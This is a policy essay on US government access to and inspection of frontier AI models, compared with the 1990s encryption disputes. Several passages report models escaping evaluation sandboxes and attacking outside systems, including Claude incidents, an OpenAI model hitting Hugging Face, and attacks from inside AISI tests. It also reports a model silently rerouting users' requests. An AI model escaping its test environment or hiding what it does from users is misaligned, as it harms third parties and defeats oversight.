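More than 25 organizations from the left and right made a similar request in September, asking the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had previewed it to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argued that this helps the biggest labs, because everyone else has to build models without knowing the rules. The complaint is strongest for small companies with closed models, since the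 program does not cover open-weight models for now.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, describes allegations that secrecy could hide corruption, which are not evidence that anyone has been corrupt. The government reached an agreement with the group in September but later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By early November, three months after the White House called the framework complete, the lawsuit had not made it public.

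### The September order and accord

On September 29 President Trump signed another order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The order did not settle who may inspect a model.

The two-page accord that Trump signed the same day has more substance. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

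- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during both training and use, including any unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

None of this gives the government access to anything. The auditors report to the company's board, and the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance likewise praised working with the companies rather than regulating them. The signatories did accept that turning the measures into law might eventually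 make sense.

The accord still shows what the industry thinks is reasonable. It covers training, which the June order's 30-day window does not, and it covers risks from biology and chemistry as well as hacking. But the administration praised self-policing three months after its officials approved OpenAI's customers one by one, so a developer would be unwise to rely on the accord to predict how the government will behave.

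### Weights in government hands

In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install o1 or another of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos, a Department of Energy laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, installed OpenAI's weights that year. It planned to share the system with the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

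OpenAI presented this as a scientific partnership, with work on disease, energy and cybersecurity as well as nuclear security. It also said that its researchers with security clearances would advise on safety and that nuclear uses would be carefully reviewed. A government laboratory can therefore hold a model's weights and still accept the maker's conditions. Holding the weights lets the laboratory run the model without the company's servers, which matters on a classified network that cannot be connected to the internet.

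Claude Gov is a less clear case. Anthropic cannot control the model after delivery, so the government has most of the practical benefits of a copy, even where a cloud company stores the files. But Anthropic's lack of control does not by itself give officials permission, or the technical means, to extract the weights and retrain them.

Agencies can also download open weights without asking anyone, and the 2026 defense act already assumes that they do.

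Each extra copy of a closed model's weights gives thieves another target. A stored escrow key poses a similar risk, but someone who steals a key also needs the messages it decrypts, whereas someone who steals weights needs only computers to run them. A classified system may well be safer than a company's own network, so a copy at Los Alamos might not add much risk, though copies at a dozen agencies would be harder to defend.

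### The case for access

A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model has an interest in finding it safe. Government testers do not profit from the launch, and some know things that companies cannot lawfully know, such as how nuclear weapons work or which tools foreign hackers use. A short delay before release also lets banks, hospitals and software companies repair flaws before criminals can use the same model to find them. The delay costs the developer some sales, but if the model is as good at hacking as Mythos 5, a month's head start could greatly benefit everyone else.

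Events in 2026 suggest that testing just before release may come too late. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models left their evaluation environments and got into other organizations' systems, Mascellino writes, and Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. These incidents happened while companies were testing their models, so an inspector who arrived 30 days before a launch could have missed them.

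In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei called for a law requiring frontier developers to assess risks and submit to outside testing. The law would put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

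An evaluator inside the laboratory could see a dangerous ability emerge and ask what the company was doing about it. Government power over training would also cover models that a company uses only internally, which no release rule would cover. But officials would have to judge a model before it exists, when they could not test its abilities. They would have to rely on forecasts, smaller models and the company's security record.

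The executive who refused the Pentagon's terms can consistently support this plan, because the power to inspect and stop models is different from the power to use them without limits. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture," meaning that an established company was seeking rules that would burden its rivals. Anthropic could afford resident evaluators more easily than a new company could, though a rule limited to the largest training projects would spare most small developers.

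OpenAI favors one federal standard that would replace state laws. Google has proposed an independent body, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, to verify voluntary safety audits. According to 高, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia defend open weights and oppose early restrictions on models themselves.

### Favoritism and testers who are also users

Under the June order, officials help decide which businesses get a powerful model first. A chosen bank can find and repair weaknesses in its own systems while its competitor waits, and a chosen security company can sell the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that no public criteria determine who qualifies. Without criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials chose a business because of security needs or as a favor to a political ally. The paper proposes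 that NIST publish criteria based on what an organization does. This would cost the government little and reveal nothing about the classified benchmark.

The same analysis objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. This slightly overstates the director's formal role, since the Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark. But the director makes the final decision, and nobody outside the government can check it for mistakes.

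The NSA has another conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones. A model that scores high on its benchmark is dangerous, but is also one that the agency's own hackers would like to have. If testers use the model to find a flaw in popular software, the agency can report the flaw for repair or keep it for spying. The June order also makes the NSA a partner in a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs, so the agency is supposed to help fix the same kinds of flaws it could use for spying.

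This arrangement is reasonable to defend because people who attack computer systems for a living are probably the best judges of whether a model can do the same, and a tester without that experience might miss the danger. The conflict of interest would matter less if the terms of access clearly barred the agency from using what it tests, or if CAISI, which runs no spying operations, had the final say.

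The Federation of American Scientists suggests bringing in federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities. But they work under contract for the defense and security agencies, so they would be less independent of those agencies than of the developers. Staffing could constrain any arrangement. The US Tech Force, a federal technical recruiting program that the June order expanded, had brought in just 10 employees by late May, according to Defense One (2026).

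### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement, often alongside the American center. It is part of the government's science department and has no legal power to demand a model or stop its release. It has been more open about results than the new American program. According to 高, it warned in a summer 2026 report that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks. Its dependence on goodwill is a weakness, because a company that dislikes its findings can withhold the next model.

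The European Union has the legal powers that Britain lacks. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can ask for access through the provider's interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

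The Commission's powers mainly cover models already on the European market, so it cannot make a developer wait for its approval before launching a model. A request for access has to state its legal basis and purpose, and a company can challenge a fine in court. The Commission also has no code-breaking agency that might want to keep using a model after testing it.

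## How far the encryption disputes predict the AI ones

Writers often use the encryption disputes to predict how the AI disputes of 2026 will end. Galligan's blog post *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through* calls "lawful access" the encryption version of "all lawful purposes." Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* compares Anthropic's position to Apple's in 2016. The law firm Jones Walker says the Clipper chip established the principle that the government's wish for access does not automatically override engineers' judgment about which safety features a product needs.

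The Clinton administration gave up key escrow, the system behind the Clipper chip, mainly because companies feared losing foreign customers, and no law or court has barred a later administration from trying again. The encryption disputes can therefore help predict the AI ones only if the conditions that defeated escrow still exist. The table lists the six conditions from the 1990s, plus sympathetic courts and a public technical failure, which probably mattered less than people think.

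| Encryption in the 1990s | Frontier models in December 2026 | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners sold comparable products | Free Chinese models trail the best American ones by months | Partly |
| Large companies feared lost sales and lobbied together | Companies bargain separately, and some want federal testing | Mostly not |
| No law could impose escrow on an unwilling company | Officials have used export law and a purchasing ban | Only for future models |
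| Allied governments declined to require escrow | Allies resent American cutoffs, but the EU and Britain test models too | Partly |
| A House majority backed a bill limiting the state | The main drafts put duties on developers | No |
| Police and spies had other sources | The Pentagon can buy other models, but an inspector needs the model itself | For use, not for inspection |
| Appeals courts sided with people who published code | Two courts disagreed about Anthropic | Partly |
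| A researcher exposed a flaw in the state's own system | The best-known failures involve the companies' models | No, and they help the state |

### Copying a model is easy, but making one is hard

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) draws the encryption parallel most explicitly. Cody argues that governments can restrict chips because they are heavy and come from a few factories, but a trained model is a file that can cross a border in seconds. He also cites a closer precedent than Clipper, the Wassenaar countries' 2013 agreement to control "intrusion software." The definition turned out to cover tools that security testers use legitimately. Researchers and companies objected, and the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule. Any rule on models like Mythos 5 faces the same difficulty, because defenders do much the same work to find flaws as attackers do.

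Cody is right that such a rule would be hard to write. His argument about files is weaker, because it applies only to a model that somebody has already published or stolen. Bernstein's encryption program ran to fewer than four pages, and a competent programmer could have written another. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill about 670 million printed pages. A thief could still send it over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes, but only after gaining access to it.

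Gretzinger's *The Chip, Not the Code* separates training a model from running it and from copying its weights. A government can do little to stop people copying or running a model whose weights are already public. But "you cannot smuggle a training run," as Gretzinger puts it, because training a frontier model takes an industrial site full of scarce chips, and encryption had no equivalent of that site.

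Commerce's June order controlled a model but not access to its abilities, because other products with similar abilities stayed on sale. Cody cites OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Britain's AI Security Institute tested on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. Cody concludes that such controls cannot hold. But GPT-5.5 was also a closed American model, and officials restricted its successor that same month. His example shows that Commerce chose too narrow a target, but it doesn't show that a wider one was impossible.

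Graylin and Rosenwasser also expect controls to fail, but they argue from chip restrictions and never mention encryption. They say that three years of these restrictions did not open a lasting gap with China. The gap narrowed, and the restrictions may have pushed Chinese companies to build cheaper open models and give them away. Cody thinks the restrictions on chipmaking equipment did slow China down. Both could be right, since Chinese companies may have had fewer good chips and used them better. Nobody can observe how far they would have got with unlimited chips, so the narrowing gap does not prove that the controls backfired.

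Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the more modest claim that people will get around any single point of control. It recommends several layers of control, including thresholds for the computing power used in training and limits on access to running models.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

In the 1990s, a foreign encryption product with a sound cipher and a 128-bit key kept the police out as well as the best American product did. But an AI model that is a few months behind the best may be noticeably worse at finding software flaws, so a control that only delays foreigners can still be useful.

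Open models may trail the frontier by only six to nine months, according to an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert cited in Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). RUSI notes that the evidence for such figures is disputed. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, so Lambert's estimate would put an open equivalent between October 2026 and January 2027. A careful software company could repair many of the flaws in its products in that time, but a hospital that takes a year to install updates would still be exposed.

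The lead may also come to matter less. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a theoretical paper from 2025, argues that extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so the advantage of very large models over "meek" ones shrinks with time. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing power halves a model's failure rate on each step of a task, and a rich company has 100 times the computing power of a poor one. When the poor company's model fails at 40% of steps, the rich company's fails at 10%. Later the rates might be 4% and 1%, narrowing the gap from 30 percentage points to 3.

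Small gaps grow over a long task, though. A model attempting a 32-step attack with no second chances would succeed with probability

(1 − failure rate per step)^32

At first the rich company's model would succeed about 3% of the time and the poor company's almost never. Later the rates would be about 72% and 27%. The better model would still be well ahead, but the cheap one would now be dangerous too. A government could use restrictions to delay this somewhat, but each month of delay would bring less benefit as cheap models became good enough for serious attacks.

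Foreign supply is also less secure than it was in the 1990s, when companies in many countries sold encryption. The leading open-weight models now come mostly from China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warned in August that Beijing could restrict future models from its own companies, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Two months later, China proposed its own export list. Models already downloaded would keep working but would fall further behind with each new generation.

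### The argument that states can win this time

In *Locked Down*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht expects the United States to bring frontier AI under control. He argues that states usually absorb powerful technologies, as they did with tanks, missiles and supercomputers, but lost the Crypto Wars because encryption was "so mercurial as to escape any grasp." AI, by contrast, depends on large data centers, nervous investors and the government's goodwill, which give officials leverage over it.

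He also thinks the control could last, because a government with the best AI could use it to monitor the chip supply, watch for competing projects and speed up its own research. He expects the government to take control gradually rather than in a sudden seizure. After each frightening incident, some part of the government would impose a restriction, then withdraw only part of it when people complained. Companies would eventually have to ask permission to release models, host them or export their weights, and officials would often refuse.

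Security officials will also keep asking questions that companies can't answer to their satisfaction. A developer can say that there probably won't be many jailbreaks, or that copying a model through its outputs would take a while. Leicht thinks these answers are honest but that no intelligence official will accept them.

His account of the encryption disputes leaves out the most important factor, the fear of lost sales. If that fear defeated escrow, then physical control over data centers does not settle the AI disputes, because an administration able to restrict a model could still decide that the lost sales would cost too much. His claim that control can last also applies only where the United States has power. Washington can inspect a data center in Texas, but using AI to hold back laboratories in Hangzhou would be much more speculative.

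Leicht is more convincing about American companies, which he thinks will accept a good deal of government control to stay competitive. The government also needs them to maintain its lead over China and support the stock market.

### A divided industry

In the 1990s, software companies could unite against escrow because almost all wanted to sell abroad. The AI industry is far less united. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told officials about the jailbreak that led to the June order. Masnick (2026) noted on the blog Techdirt that venture capitalists who had accused President Biden of wanting to shut down powerful models were now cheering President Trump for doing it. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites reports that other leading developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

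RUSI offers a plausible explanation. Without shared rules about who gets access to models, each company negotiates alone, and one that has just been called a supply chain risk is poorly placed to refuse. Trusted partners of the government can also win contracts that their competitors don't get. A common standard would not remove the pressure, but a company could cite it when officials asked for more.

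Foreign sales still matter to some companies. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services there. Semafor suggested that the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic could remind foreign customers how much power Washington has over American technology companies. If those customers leave in large numbers, the industry may unite again, but there is little public evidence yet that they are leaving.

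### The freedom to walk away

An AI company's main protection in negotiations with the Pentagon is that it can stop selling. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* points out that OpenAI negotiated limits on surveillance and weapons but can enforce them only by leaving if the government breaks them. Anthropic assumed it was also free to leave, and the Pentagon responded by trying to cut it off from other customers.

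New purchasing rules could remove even that protection. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), officials were drafting rules that would require AI suppliers to grant the government irrevocable rights to any lawful use. The rules would work a little like key escrow, because the state would get what it might need before any dispute arose, and the company could not take it back.

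An irrevocable right covers only the model the government already has. Agencies depend on a few companies for better versions, and those companies depend on researchers who can resign. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* makes this argument about China, where officials could take over a laboratory more easily than in the United States but might drive away the researchers who made it valuable. The same must be true of an American laboratory, probably more so, since its researchers can change employers more freely.

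For this reason, The Cairo Review predicts "soft nationalization" in the United States. Companies would stay privately owned but operate like regulated strategic infrastructure. Officials would first demand information about models, then attach conditions to training and release, and later bring the companies into classified work. An outright takeover would follow only if those measures failed or a crisis struck. The Cairo Review also predicts that each new government power over releases would make open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive.

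### Congress and the courts

The SAFE bill would have limited the government's power over encryption, whereas the main bills on frontier AI would mostly regulate the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a bipartisan draft Great American AI Act by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. It appeared in the same week as OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which asks Congress to apply nationally the requirements that California, New York and Illinois share. A Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization," although The Cairo Review reads this as contingency planning.

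A law that regulates companies can still restrain officials if it defines what they may demand and when. Leicht therefore wants Congress to pass even a modest bill soon, and supports another proposal by Trahan and Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act. He worries that legislators who wait for a disaster will give the executive more power, as they did with the PATRIOT Act after September 11. He admits that a bill passed quickly might be worse.

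Bernstein sought protection against licensing, but the courts offer AI companies a different kind of protection. Judge Lin's 2026 ruling for Anthropic protected the company from punishment for criticizing the government, and it depended heavily on officials' public statements. A company would find it much harder to win on that ground against an administration that imposed the same measures quietly and recorded a careful explanation for them.

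*Bernstein* would be most useful to someone who wanted to publish open weights. A rule requiring developers to get approval before publishing weights would resemble the licensing system that the Ninth Circuit panel rejected in its withdrawn opinion. A rule on selling hosted access looks more like ordinary business regulation, because the developer provides a service without publishing anything. The outcome is uncertain even for open weights, since no appeals court has decided whether weights are speech.

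The panel's objections are still useful to anyone designing an approval system. The panel wanted clear grounds for refusing a license, a firm deadline and a right to go to court. Officials could include all of these in a review of AI models without revealing what is in the classified tests.

### Why models give the state a better case for inspection

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. Criminals can use it too, but only to hide evidence of a crime such as a robbery, whereas an AI model can help them plan one. A model can also harm people who never chose to use it. Leicht mentions an OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Incidents like this one make people want more government supervision, whereas opponents of escrow could point to a flaw that Blaze found in the government's own system.

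Leicht also says, without giving details, that Anthropic's systems launched cyberattacks from inside the testing environments of Britain's AI Security Institute. If he is right, this may be the closest thing in AI to a public failure of state access, because a model that a government was testing would have put outsiders at risk.

Galligan compares removing a model's guardrails to putting a back door in a cipher. He distinguishes limits that the company trains into the weights from limits that it applies while people use the model. The comparison is reasonable for limits in the weights, because a model trained to refuse nothing would be dangerous if somebody stole it. It doesn't work for the Pentagon's contract, because other customers' models would have been as safe as before if Anthropic had dropped its two restrictions on military use. Apple could argue that a tool for opening one phone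 endangered other phones, but Anthropic's objection had to rest on what the Pentagon might do with the model.

Inspecting an AI model need not weaken it, because a tester who sends it questions leaves nothing behind for a criminal to exploit. In the encryption disputes, engineers warned that an access system is itself worth attacking. That warning applies to AI when the government keeps a copy of the weights or a version without safeguards.

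How far inspection should go is harder to settle. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) sets out a demanding rule, under which companies could release frontier models only when the government could assure the public that the models were safe and aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals people intend. No government could honestly give that assurance today, because testing can miss rare failures, so the rule, taken literally, would stop all releases. A rule requiring companies to find and reduce serious risks would be easier to apply.

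In early June, five months before he proposed putting evaluators inside laboratories, Dario Amodei asked that the government be able to block or reverse a release when outside assessors found an unacceptable risk, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, doubted that tests tied to a release date would work well, because everyone would be under pressure to finish them quickly. She preferred checking the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter, which would also cover models that a company never sells but that employees could misuse or spies could steal.

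*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* also proposes classifying dangerous AI research. The administration has already tried to limit some research less formally. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused.

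In the 1990s officials could not contain cryptographic mathematics because academics and amateurs around the world were publishing it. In 2026 they could at least try to contain it by calling three companies. But OpenAI and Anthropic found the weaknesses in encryption independently in the same year, which suggests that others could find them too and that a government probably could not keep them secret for long.

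### From reading to acting

An escrowed key lets a government read a suspect's messages, while an unrestricted model lets it analyze information about millions of people, draw conclusions and act on them. Suppose an agency already collects 200 million messages a day and an analyst can read 2,000 a day. The agency would need 100,000 analysts to read everything, and would have to trust them all to keep the work secret. With a capable model, it might need only a few hundred people to supervise the work. Encryption would offer no protection, because the agency would already have the messages in readable form.

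Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* focuses on this danger. Governments will use frontier AI in areas where only they may act, such as war, intelligence and punishing crime, and the checks on those powers are already weak. An official who thinks an order is illegal can refuse it or carry it out slowly. As AI replaces officials, fewer people will be able to do either. Forethought thinks this undermines ordinary checks and balances and could at worst make a coup possible.

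Replacing staff with AI could also make some abuses easier to detect, because a computer can record every instruction it receives, which no office full of people does. Those records help only if someone outside the operation can read them. Government contracts often forbid the company from keeping any data, and legislatures often lack the access and staff to check, according to Forethought.

Developers could instead train models to refuse illegal orders. That would replace some of the human refusals lost when AI takes over people's work, but somebody would have to decide what counts as illegal. If the company decides, the Pentagon's complaint about an unelected supplier becomes serious. If the agency giving the order decides, the refusal is worthless. Congress could set the rule in advance, but a model might still misjudge a particular case.

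### Who ends up with the power

The Stimson Center opposes tight restrictions because they leave control of AI with a few companies and agencies. It cites Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 as an example. The model passed requests to an older model, without telling the user, if they looked to the company like attempts to copy Fable 5. Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible two days after the launch.

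The center would instead put money and attention into defense, especially into repairing software flaws faster. It notes that the administration proposed cutting the cybersecurity agency CISA by $700 million for 2027. This is a strong criticism, because the government says it is restricting models to gain time for repairs. But better defenses would take years to build, and the center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. The center also prefers open models, but doesn't fully address the risk that attackers can download them too.

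Other writers disagree about whom to fear. *Misalignment by design*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, says the greatest danger is a government made more powerful by AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that power can concentrate in either companies or states, with similar results for everyone else, and counts five companies that control the main models. Keeping officials away from AI would limit state power but leave those five companies in control.

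The podcast host Rob Wiblin has spent years asking for more government oversight of frontier AI, and in March 2026 he had to explain why he opposed the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. His positions were consistent, because a safety rule is set in advance and applies to every company, while the Pentagon punished one company for refusing a particular deal.

The two powers are harder to separate once officials can block a release. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, warns that an administration able to hold up a company's revenue can extract unrelated concessions. It cites China, where regulators began with a light registration system and then withheld approval until models reflected "core socialist values." Graylin and Rosenwasser call the same system a success, because more than 700 models had completed registration by the end of 2025 and the industry still moved fast.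 Both descriptions can be accurate, since officials can use government review to control what models say without slowing the industry down.

### Proposed safeguards

Leicht considers some government control inevitable, and partly justified, so he looks for ways to divide it. His main proposals are:

- **Civilian agencies.** Keep CAISI and similar bodies involved, because Congress and the public can check their work more easily than an intelligence agency's.
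- **Outside evaluators.** Build up independent testing organizations until they are better at the job than the NSA.
- **Incident investigators.** Set up a body with the power to demand documents but not to regulate, like the one that investigates American plane crashes.
- **Whistleblowers.** Protect people who report abuses, including those who work on defense projects.

Events have since gone against Leicht's first proposal. In October President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force is supposed to consult consumers, religious groups and AI companies, among others. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice, and he says only that agency has enough skilled people to test the best models. Leicht's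 second proposal is meant to answer that argument. But RUSI observes that some outside evaluators are already moving closer to the national security agencies, and that there is no agreement on how much access an evaluator needs. An evaluator that depends on the NSA for its methods or clearances would be a weak check on the agency.

RUSI wants its shared standard to include published criteria for who gets access and a way for those left out to object. It contrasts the secret American threshold with the EU's power to evaluate models, which is based on a published law.

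These proposals deal mainly with how the state inspects models and decides who gets them. They do less to address what an agency does with a model on a classified network, where the company cannot see the requests and outside evaluators have no reason to be present. Leicht's protection for whistleblowers does apply there, but it depends on people seeing what the agency does, and Forethought fears that AI will leave fewer people in a position to see it. An agency could partly make up for that by keeping a complete record of what it asks its models to do and giving the record to an inspector who does not answer to the people running the operation.
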